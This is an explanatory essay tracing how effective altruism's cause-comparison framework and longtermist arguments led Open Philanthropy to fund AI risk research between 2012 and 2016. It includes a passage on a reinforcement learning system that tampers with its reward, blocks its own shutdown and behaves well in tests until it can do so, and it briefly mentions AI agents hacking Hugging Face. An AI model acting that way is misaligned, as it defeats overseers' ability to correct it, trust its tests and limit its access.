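# How effective altruism's focus on neglected catastrophic risks drew money and people into AI risk research

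## How effective altruism compares causes, and what counts as a catastrophic risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources. It took shape between about 2007 and 2012 among philosophers and students in Oxford and donors in the United States, and its early members mostly gave money to fight disease and poverty in the poorest countries. From about 2012, some of its funders and career advisers turned to global catastrophic risks, which are risks of harm severe enough to disrupt civilisation worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. They worked first on pandemics and then on AI, on a larger scale. Their grants, training programmes and career advice drew people into AI risk research, the technical and policy work to reduce catastrophic harm from advanced AI.

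The reasoning behind this change of direction combines a method for comparing causes with an argument about how many people may live in the future.

### From the duty to rescue to the choice of a cause

The movement's moral starting point is *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), an essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer wrote about nine million refugees from East Bengal and argued that anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant ought to do it. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. The principle makes no allowance for distance, so a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. Singer also argued that the presence of other potential helpers does not reduce the duty, since idle bystanders would not excuse anyone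 from pulling the child out. If Singer is right on both points, people ought to treat giving to famine relief as an obligation rather than as generosity.

Peter Singer's essay did not tell donors which relief fund to choose. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good per dollar and to publish the reasoning. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Its page *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits the essay with inspiring the modern effective giving movement.

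Figures from health economics persuaded many early members. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a comparison of health treatments that Ord had shown to MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, who founded the organisation in 2011. The best treatments did about 10 times as much good per dollar as the average and 60 times as much as the median. Errors in the original analysis overstated the top result, but the best treatments stayed at the top after correction. The gap between rich and poor countries in the cost of saving a life was even larger. Many US government agencies will spend over $1 million to save a life, while GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000.

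If the choice between malaria relief and an ordinary health programme at home matters that much, the choice of cause may matter more than the choice of charity within it. But causes are hard to compare. Although researchers can test bed nets in a randomised trial, no trial will compare them with arms control. Donors who wanted to look beyond global health needed a rougher way to compare causes.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

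Around 2013, as GiveWell's staff began to look beyond charities with a measurable record, Karnofsky set out three tests for choosing a cause. Importance is how large the problem is, neglectedness is how few resources it already gets, and tractability is how far extra work would reduce it. Open Philanthropy, the funder that grew out of this work, later used the same tests to choose AI as a focus.

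80,000 Hours then gave the tests a mathematical form, with help from Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group on long-term risks, as *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) acknowledges. The quantity a donor wants to know is the good done per extra dollar, and it factors into three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

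The first ratio is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. The middle units cancel, so the equation is true by definition. It is useful only because the three parts may be easier to estimate than the whole.

Suppose two problems, A and B, differ only in how much the world already spends on them. They are equally large, because solving 1% of either would give people 1,000 extra years of healthy life, and equally tractable, because each 1% increase in resources would solve 0.1% of either.

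| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Present spending per year | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of the problem solved | 1% | 0.01% |
| Healthy years gained | 1,000 | 10 |

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, so the user adds scores instead of multiplying. A problem that receives $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness and one that receives $1 billion scores 4, which means an extra million dollars does 100 times as much good on the first problem if the two are otherwise equal. Actual differences in spending can be larger. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, a ratio of more than 3,000.

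The result depends on an assumption about diminishing returns. Funders tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money does less. The example also assumes that doubling a field's resources buys the same progress whether the field goes from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Progress then grows with the logarithm of spending, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the current budget. 80,000 Hours thinks this pattern is the most likely. If progress in both fields instead grew with the square root of spending, the hundredfold difference in budgets would make the next dollar only ten times as valuable in the smaller field.

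### Where a small budget misleads

Returns may not diminish in a very small field. A vaccine trial that needs $20 million yields nothing if funding stops at $5 million, and a new research subject may need a few senior people, a place to publish and some students before any of them gets far. Until the field reaches that size, an extra dollar does little unless more follow. The equation is also misleading here, because the percentage increase from one more dollar grows without limit as current spending approaches zero, which makes a problem that nobody works on look infinitely promising. 80,000 Hours guards against this by assuming that somebody already spends at least $1 million a year on any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. It also argues for some early work on untouched problems because the first attempts show whether progress is possible, though this is a better reason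 for a small grant than for a large programme.

A problem may also be neglected because nothing can be done about it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Only a tiny number of research institutes try to prevent ageing at its source, and many scientists stay away because they think the problem is too hard. Neglect is a good sign only where others stay away for bad reasons, such as placing little value on the people who would benefit.

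In principle, the tractability term corrects for this, since a hopeless problem scores near zero. But 80,000 Hours says tractability is typically the hardest of the three terms to score, because it requires a forecast. Neglectedness is easier to measure, since a researcher can look up budgets and count staff. When a problem has no record of past successes, the argument for working on it can easily end up depending mostly on neglectedness.

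The measurement also has problems. A narrowly defined problem tends to score higher than a broad one, so malaria will look more pressing than global health, and an advocate can raise a cause's score by redefining it. Much useful work is also missed because it happens under other names. A count of anti-ageing institutes, for example, would leave out general biomedical research, which has probably produced most of the progress against ageing. *Evaluation Frameworks*, a post by a writer within the movement, argues more generally that the three tests only approximate the marginal effect of a donation, and that donors should estimate that effect directly where they can.

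Users of the framework concede much of this. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of four points between two causes as reasonable grounds for preferring the higher-scoring one and a gap of three or less as a close call, and it does not believe the ten-thousandfold differences that its own scores sometimes produce. According to the essay *Effective Altruism*, on the blog Thing of Things, very few people try to solve the equation. They use it as a way of thinking, which directs their attention towards large problems with small budgets, and global catastrophic risks fit that description unusually well.

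### Catastrophic and existential risks

Writers set different thresholds for what counts as a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) uses the term for events bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to extinction. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* counts only events that kill at least 5 billion people. COVID-19 falls far below that threshold, since 80,000 Hours estimates that it most likely killed more than 20 million people.

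Existential risks are the most extreme catastrophic risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, gave the term its usual meaning. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The second part of the definition covers futures in which humanity survives but never recovers from a collapse, or reaches an advanced state that is irreparably bad, such as a small population living in misery while great technological powers go unused.

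The distinction greatly affects the estimated risk. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of about a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years, and about a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe resulting from nuclear war. On this view, most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could eventually rebuild. A funder concerned mainly with deaths in this century will rank nuclear war high, while one concerned mainly with existential risk will put more weight on the few dangers that might leave no survivors or no way to recover. Bostrom lists advanced biotechnology and machine intelligence among those dangers.

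### Why future generations make these risks look large and neglected

The case for that second ranking goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is the greater one, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would end human history, which could continue for another billion years.

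Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate how much extinction would destroy. Bostrom counted about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, and supposed that ten billion people could live around each. On those figures, each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that a utilitarian who wants to maximise total well-being should put safety far ahead of faster technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can influence lasts years or decades, so such a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save 1% of a future measured in billions of years, which is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

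The argument holds even if humans never settle space. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom supposed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people alive at any time, which gives at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or one part in 10⁸, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Numbers this large dominate the importance term in any comparison with present-day causes.

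Extinction risk is neglected partly because safety from extinction is a public good. Everybody benefits from it, including those who do not pay, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. Bostrom added that most of the beneficiaries do not exist yet, so even a world government would capture only a small part of the value for its own citizens. Future people cannot vote or buy anything now, so a donor who values them much more than other people do should expect to find good opportunities that nobody has taken. Open Philanthropy's 2014 survey found only a few small organisations working on global catastrophic risks in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year.

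MacAskill and others later gave the name longtermism to the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its supporters often present it as an extension of Singer's point about distance. 80,000 Hours asks its readers to imagine broken glass in a forest that cuts a child's foot a hundred years from now, and most people agree that the date makes no difference to the wrong. But the child in this example will exist and be hurt, whereas the astronomical figures mostly count people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Treating their absence as a loss to be weighed against harm to the living requires a further claim, as Bostrom acknowledged in 2003. If only people who exist or will exist anyway count, and no one alive today lives long enough to share in the settlement of space, then extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of some six billion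 people. Reducing the risk would then be very important but would not dominate everything else, and it would fall in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, leaves Bostrom's moral premises alone and attacks the calculation. Suppose each century of human life has a value *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction *r* in every century. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − *r*, through two (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is then:

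*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Advocates of work on existential risk often put that risk at 10–20% this century. At 20% the sum comes to 4*v*, so the future is worth only as much as four centuries rather than an astronomical amount, because humanity will almost certainly not survive to see the rest of it.

Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. Survival is worth 5*v*, for this century and the four expected afterwards, so adding two percentage points to the chance of survival is worth 0.02 × 5*v*, or a tenth of a century of human life. That is a lot of good by ordinary standards, but it is not astronomical. The result is the same whatever the starting risk. When risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth removes more of it, but the future is also less valuable, and in this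 model the two effects cancel exactly. Making later centuries more valuable than the present one helps only a little while risk stays high. If value grows by one *v* each century, the same programme is worth half a century of human life at its present value.

Thorstad finds one good reply for longtermists, which is that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a time of perils. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by one-tenth if risk stays at 20% throughout that period and then falls. The values below are in centuries of human life.

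| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing a catastrophic risk now loses almost all its value if the period of danger is long. Thorstad compares this to the situation of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts only for the weekend, but if it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

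The dispute therefore depends on whether risk will fall soon, and by how much. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect it to fall (growing wisdom, richer societies that spend more on safety, and the settlement of other planets) and finds none of them strong enough. Settling Mars, for instance, would protect humanity from asteroids but hardly from a hostile superintelligent machine. Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, that advanced AI might end the period of danger by managing other risks. This is a large omission in the case of AI, since anyone who expects AI to determine humanity's prospects within a century or two has a reason to expect a short time of perils.

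Funders knew about this problem long before Thorstad's paper. In September 2013 Shulman, then a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, told the staff preparing Open Philanthropy's survey that under constant risk the chance of survival decays exponentially. Shulman expected risk to fall, partly because many dangers come with new technologies and there should be fewer surprises left as humanity nears the limits of what is possible. Uncertainty also weakens the objection. Someone who gives only a one-in-ten chance to the most favourable case in the table, and expects almost nothing otherwise, would still value the programme at about 16 centuries. The work can therefore still be valuable if Thorstad's argument is right, but a high estimate of present danger is not enough to show that its value is astronomical. That conclusion also requires a forecast about distant centuries,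 for which there is little evidence.

The other reply is that the work can be justified without counting benefits to people in the distant future. Thorstad allows that benefits to people alive today might justify some of it, and Shulman and Thornley make the case at length. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Treating these risks as independent, they get a combined risk of at least 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, out of a world population of nine billion. This gives the average US citizen about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, of the kind governments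 already use, supports much more spending on prevention even if future generations do not matter.

Ord's figures are judgements, and the one for AI, which contributes most to the total, is the most speculative. Even if the estimates were ten times too high, the danger would match that of driving, which governments spend a good deal to reduce. But counting only people alive today justifies government spending more easily than it justifies a donation. A programme that saves American lives at $1 million each may pass a federal agency's test and still compare badly with a malaria charity that saves a child for $3,000. To justify choosing catastrophic risks over global health, a donor needs either to give some weight to future people or to have evidence that there are unusually cheap ways of reducing the risk.

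### Concern about AI before effective altruism

People were worrying about AI before effective altruism began. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI, but he soon came to think that such a system would be dangerous unless its makers found a way to give it safe goals. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and in 2008 he and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited a collection of essays on global catastrophic risks. REF's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study for Britain's assessment of university research, lists nuclear war, biological weapons and advanced nanotechnology among the book's subjects. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website on reasoning and bias whose readers also discussed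 AI at length. People in these circles shared the new movement's taste for explicit probabilities and its willingness to follow an argument to an odd conclusion, and in Oxford the two groups were also neighbours. In 2010, a year after launching Giving What We Can, Ord published a paper on estimating very unlikely disasters with Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours says that researchers at the institute first introduced its staff to the implications of caring about future generations. Most members of the movement still put global poverty first at this stage, and the AI groups were very small. When Open Philanthropy surveyed the field in 2014, the two largest organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each had a budget of about $1.1 million a year.

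## How Open Philanthropy came to fund AI risk, 2012–2016

Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a project GiveWell announced in September 2011. Most of the money came from Good Ventures, a foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had started the same year. Karnofsky already knew the argument about AI. He had met people in the Singularity Institute's circle in 2007 and enjoyed their ideas, but for years he did not think those ideas should affect where GiveWell sent money. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for a donor.

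### The 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute

GiveWell's readers kept asking for an evaluation of the Singularity Institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend it. The institute thought someone might build an artificial general intelligence, a machine far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. It believed such a machine would reshape the world to suit its goals and that nobody could stop it. The institute therefore wanted to develop a theory of "Friendliness" for giving the machine goals in harmony with human ones.

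Karnofsky doubted that anyone could rely on a theory of this kind. He put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the institute switched on a machine, even after a hundred of the world's best experts had checked the argument for its safety. By the institute's own reasoning, a small mistake in the machine's goals or its model of the world would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them in stages.

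He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps considers many routes, scores each one and displays the best, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called such software a tool, in contrast to an agent, which carries out the action it calculates would best serve its aim. Programmers can usually separate calculating an action from carrying it out, and nearly all existing software ran as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to do the same. A powerful tool could even help people design a safe agent by experiment. On this view, the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach, and its work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction but was more likely to raise it than to lower it.

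The institute's scenario also depended on a sudden jump from specialised programs to a general intelligence. If specialised programs improved gradually, they might change the world so much that a theory written in 2012 would be useless by the time anyone needed it. Karnofsky thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

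Much of the post was about the organisation rather than its ideas. Karnofsky wrote that the institute had few impressive endorsements and published little, and that its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational without having achieved much to show it. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it.

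Some supporters replied that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation when the stakes were so high. Karnofsky rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. If a large enough reward can make up for any nonzero probability, however small, the victim has to hand over the wallet to anyone who promises enough. The institute's leading figures also rejected the argument and thought donors should support the institute only if its case was strong.

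Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and accepted most of the criticism of its management. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky argued that calling a system a tool did not make its mathematics much easier to get right. Another commenter, a systems administrator, said that administrators often start with a program that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, let it act by itself so that they no longer have to be involved. AI developers later did much the same. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The prediction that advanced AI would stay a tool by default has therefore held up poorly, but the point about untested theories and the criticism of the institute's management still hold up.

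Karnofsky rejected the charity in his critique, but he called reducing global catastrophic risks a relatively promising area and said that GiveWell Labs would investigate it. He advised donors who cared about these risks to set money aside until better organisations appeared.

### Why the silence of experts stopped counting against the cause

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that any very important subject would have a community of experts. Hardly any computer scientists endorsed the institute's arguments, so he supposed that they had good objections they weren't bothering to state. He became less sure of this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed to have no particular reason for dismissing the risk. Most were not interested in it, and some avoided the topic for fear of looking unserious.

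GiveWell's staff began a short investigation in January 2014 and interviewed three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. The staff wanted to know whether researchers were ignoring AI risk because they had good reason to think nothing needed doing yet, or only because nobody had looked into it. By June, Karnofsky guessed that the second explanation was right.

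Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out later that year. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it presented the Singularity Institute's long-standing arguments more clearly, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it. Instead it attracted wide and mostly favourable attention. Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, agreed that there was a value alignment problem, meaning that it is hard to give a machine goals that match human values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak and noticed that none of the critics relied on his own distinction between tools and agents.

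The Future of Life Institute, a small Boston non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, then organised a conference on the subject. Open Philanthropy paused its investigation and sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt. In an open letter that followed, prominent researchers and heads of AI laboratories called for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". Karnofsky took the conference and the letter as proof that there was no strong hidden case against the cause.

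The letter was broad, however, and many signatories may have had ordinary software failures in mind. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the published result of the investigation, acknowledged this but argued that it made little difference. If the signatories were worried about losing control of advanced AI, experts shared the concern. If they had signed without thinking about that risk, the people best placed to examine it were not doing so, which was also a reason to prepare. Because this argument reaches the same conclusion on either reading, the letter itself adds little support. The letter was fair evidence that researchers would welcome money for safety work, but it gave little indication of how likely a catastrophe was.

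### The 2015 ranking

In early 2015 Open Philanthropy published an update on which catastrophic risks it would work on. Within six months, it wanted to be close to making at least one "big bet", meaning a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million. Biosecurity, work to prevent or limit harm from natural, accidental or deliberate disease outbreaks, ranked first, and the top goal was to hire a specialist to lead it. A second group contained AI, geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and projects that might reduce several risks at once.

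Open Philanthropy considered biological threats the most dangerous risk on its list, except possibly AI, and was fairly convinced that it could improve the world's preparations for them. Governments already spent a lot on biosecurity but private donors spent little, so a donor might improve how governments used their much larger budgets. Some projects would help against both natural pandemics now and engineered ones later. The field was also complicated, since local, national and international bodies all worked on it, and someone would need to study it full time. The recent Ebola outbreak in West Africa might bring in new money, but Open Philanthropy did not expect others to fund most of the promising projects soon.

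The risks in the second group also seemed serious, and Open Philanthropy saw useful work on them that nobody was funding. It ranked them lower because it had unanswered questions about them or knew of too few places to send money. Few researchers or organisations worked on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, so a specialist in it might have to persuade people to enter the field before making any grants. Geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the Sun, can damage electricity grids, and the consultant David Roodman was still checking conflicting claims about how much harm a severe one would do. Few researchers worked on AI risk either, and the field had just received an unusually large gift.

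After the conference, Elon Musk committed $10 million for the Future of Life Institute to distribute to research on keeping AI beneficial. This was several times the combined annual budget of the two largest groups in the field. The gift, like the letter, made the cause seem more serious, but it was now less clear what another donor could add. Karnofsky later wrote that the developments that convinced him the cause was important might have convinced other people too, so that it would stop being neglected just as he came to care about it.

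AI's lower rank therefore reflected doubt about where to send money more than doubt about the danger. The response to Musk's gift removed some of that doubt. More than 300 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute for grants totalling nearly $100 million, about ten times what Musk had given. An expert panel reviewed the proposals, and Open Philanthropy thought many of the academics who applied were strong. This was better evidence than the number of applicants, which showed only that researchers wanted money, and some would have relabelled work they were doing anyway. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, a copy of the grant record, dates Open Philanthropy's contribution of $1.2 million to August 2015. Open Philanthropy then asked Daniel Dewey, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, to survey the whole field.

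### The case for AI in May 2016

By spring 2016, AI had moved from the second group to the top. In May, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make the cause a major priority that year and give it more senior staff time than any other. He based his case on the three tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

The argument for importance relied on a forecast. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) had introduced the term transformative AI for AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could qualify without matching humans at everything, for example if it could do the jobs that employed most full-time workers in 2016 at a similar cost. Karnofsky put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly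 confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

The forecast was based partly on a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked leading AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of a machine that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky did not trust these answers much, because he thought most respondents had given them off the cuff. He put more weight on conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they had listed the main abilities that AI still lacked and discussed how researchers might achieve each one. The list did not seem very long, and several of the problems might share a solution. None clearly needed decades of trial and error. Their combined estimate of the chance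 of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%.

A list like this can include only the obstacles its authors thought of, and people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about its progress. The forecast runs until 2036, and no single outcome can show whether 10% was the right figure. But the main worry in 2016 was that the estimate was too high, and progress since then makes it seem more likely that it was too low. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026 by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), treats it as a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years.

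Karnofsky expected AI's effects to be mostly good, but he worried about two kinds of catastrophe: misuse by authoritarian governments or terrorists, and accidents in which a powerful system pursued a badly specified goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, since people would take precautions, but he thought the stakes were so high that even a modest chance mattered. He thought they were so much higher than in any US policy issue Open Philanthropy had explored that they more than made up for a 90% chance that transformative AI would not arrive within 20 years.

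This reasoning looks like the "even a chance" argument that Karnofsky had rejected in 2012, but he said the difference was where the probability came from. He still refused to act on a number that someone had chosen only because nobody could prove it was lower. The 10% came from an investigation that could have produced a much smaller figure, such as if the list of missing abilities had been long and varied. He also said he could tell 10% from 5%, and he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less. The distinction is sound, but the investigation covered only when transformative AI might arrive. He had no comparable estimate of how likely it was to cause a disaster or how much a grant would reduce that chance.

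In assessing how neglected the field was, Karnofsky distinguished AI research, which was large and growing, from research on the risks of AI. Only a few organisations specialised in the risks. Most had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream machine learning. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, a research company he had helped to fund, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private donor on a similar scale.

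Karnofsky's main reservation had long been tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a hundred years away, and early work on its safety could easily be wasted. He used to think that future AI would be so unlike existing systems that no technical work done in advance would apply to it. He changed his mind partly because of the new forecast, since any system built within 20 years was more likely to resemble those of 2016. He had also learned of technical problems that researchers could already study.

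One such problem concerned reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as possible. A program learning to play a video game gets its reward from the score, which it can raise only by playing well. A more capable system acting in the real world might find that it could tamper with its reward signal and then prevent anyone from switching it off or repairing it. Tests might not reveal the problem, because the system would behave well until it could do this.

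Karnofsky also argued that even if the early research proved useless, grants could increase the number of people, especially those with technical training, who understood the risks and would be ready when better research became possible. He thought philanthropy was particularly good at supporting a new field patiently over many years. This is an argument for field-building, spending meant to increase the number and skill of people working on a problem rather than to solve it directly. Field-building protects the funder against being wrong about any one research project, but it assumes that somebody will eventually find useful work to do and that what people learn in the meantime will help them do it. Karnofsky partly conceded this when he wrote that the field would grow best if the people in it were already doing plausibly useful work. He concluded that tractability was only reasonable, but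 that the cause did well enough on the other two tests to make up for it.

### The plan, the interviews and the doubts

Karnofsky saw little work on AI risk that was ready to fund. This would normally have counted against a cause, because Open Philanthropy was short of staff time rather than money. He planned to start with grants to existing groups, then to support technical research through university centres, workshops and calls for proposals, and to pay for independent analysis of policy. He also planned "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and other programmes to increase the number of people who knew both machine learning and the arguments about risk. He thought government regulation of AI would probably do more harm than good at that stage, and he worried that people paid to study misuse would have a reason to seek attention and so bring regulation closer.

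Before the announcement, Open Philanthropy's staff asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside their circle and spoke to 25. They made a particular effort to find sceptics. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were students or junior researchers. Most had not thought much about the risks, though most seemed to support Open Philanthropy's general aims. A couple were highly sceptical, fewer than the staff had expected. Karnofsky said the interviews made him slightly more confident in the plan.

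These conversations could justify little more than a small change. They were often short, and because they were confidential, nobody outside could check the summary. Several well-known researchers whom the staff expected to be sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably contained too few sceptics. Interviewees also had a reason to be encouraging, since the foundation interviewing them was preparing to fund research in their field. The interviews are better evidence that few researchers had considered the question than that those who considered it would agree with Karnofsky.

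Karnofsky listed his main doubts at the end of the announcement:

- His forecast of when transformative AI might arrive was highly debatable, and he could not publish everything behind it.
- He and his colleagues might be in an "echo chamber", with their closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing what they already believed.
- Publicity about the risks might lead to exaggerated news stories and then to bad regulation.
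- AI laboratories and other researchers might do all the necessary work without Open Philanthropy's money.
- It might be futile to plan for a technology so distant and so poorly understood.
- Catastrophic accidents might turn out to be fairly easy to prevent, so that early work would look like a waste.

He went ahead because he thought a foundation like Open Philanthropy should take large risks, and he planned to review the decision in about a year.

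### How much came from argument and how much from friends

The worry about an echo chamber had a clear basis. Karnofsky described Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt as close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had come from the Future of Humanity Institute. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (September 2016), he acknowledged that changes in his social circle had helped change his views, though he called their role relatively minor.

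The order of events supports him to some extent. He had known people in this community since 2007 and went to one of its conferences in 2011, but he was still unpersuaded when he published his critique in 2012. Much of what later persuaded him was public, such as the reception of Bostrom's book, the open letter and the rapid progress of machine learning. Reinforcement learning made building an agent look easier than he had supposed, and deep learning, which trains large networks on data, produced systems whose reasoning was very hard to inspect. Both weakened his argument that advanced AI would probably be a transparent tool.

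He had also become less suspicious of plans that nobody could test quickly. When GiveWell was founded, he believed that good ideas nearly always came from trying something, seeing the result and adjusting. He found more exceptions than he expected when he read about the history of philanthropy and science. Bell Laboratories and the American defence research agency DARPA had produced valuable technology through risky, long-term projects with little competition or outside pressure. He still preferred causes with measurable results, but he no longer avoided a cause because it lacked them.

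Social influence is harder to rule out in Karnofsky's decisions about whom to trust. He concluded that no academic field had real expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). He also became more inclined to believe an argument because people in effective altruism took it seriously. But people who spend years studying an unusual danger are mostly those who already find the case for it convincing. If they are the best experts available, outside disagreement counts for less, and a funder who is wrong will find it harder to discover the mistake. Karnofsky's search for critics only reduced this problem, because he and his advisers also judged which criticisms were good.

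The public evidence gave Open Philanthropy good reason to study the risk and make some grants. Its decision to put AI above its other causes also depended on the forecast, since Karnofsky said he would have given AI a lower priority without it. The forecast was based mainly on unpublished discussions among a few friends, so the echo chamber could have distorted it more than any other part of the reasoning. But these friends were also well placed to predict AI progress. Amodei, for example, later co-founded Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies.

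Karnofsky's account also announced grants to help effective altruism grow, with Beckstead in charge. Karnofsky thought supporting people who shared a donor's values was among the best uses of the donor's money, and he considered this community the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group. The grants would help supply future staff for the AI programme, but they also meant Open Philanthropy would be funding the growth of the community whose influence on its judgement had worried him four months earlier.

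### What counted as the field in 2015 and 2016

The claim that AI risk was neglected depended on a narrow count of who was working on it. In 2015 GiveWell listed five organisations: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The first two had about $1 million a year each, and the other three were too new to have published figures.

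This count left out much related work. The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals covered software verification and security, which computer scientists had studied for decades. Open Philanthropy's advisers, like ordinary users, wanted machine-learning systems that gave reasons people could understand and kept working in new conditions. The count also left out OpenAI, whose founding donors had pledged $1 billion. A tenth of that pledge, if spent on safety, would be many times the combined budgets of the five organisations.

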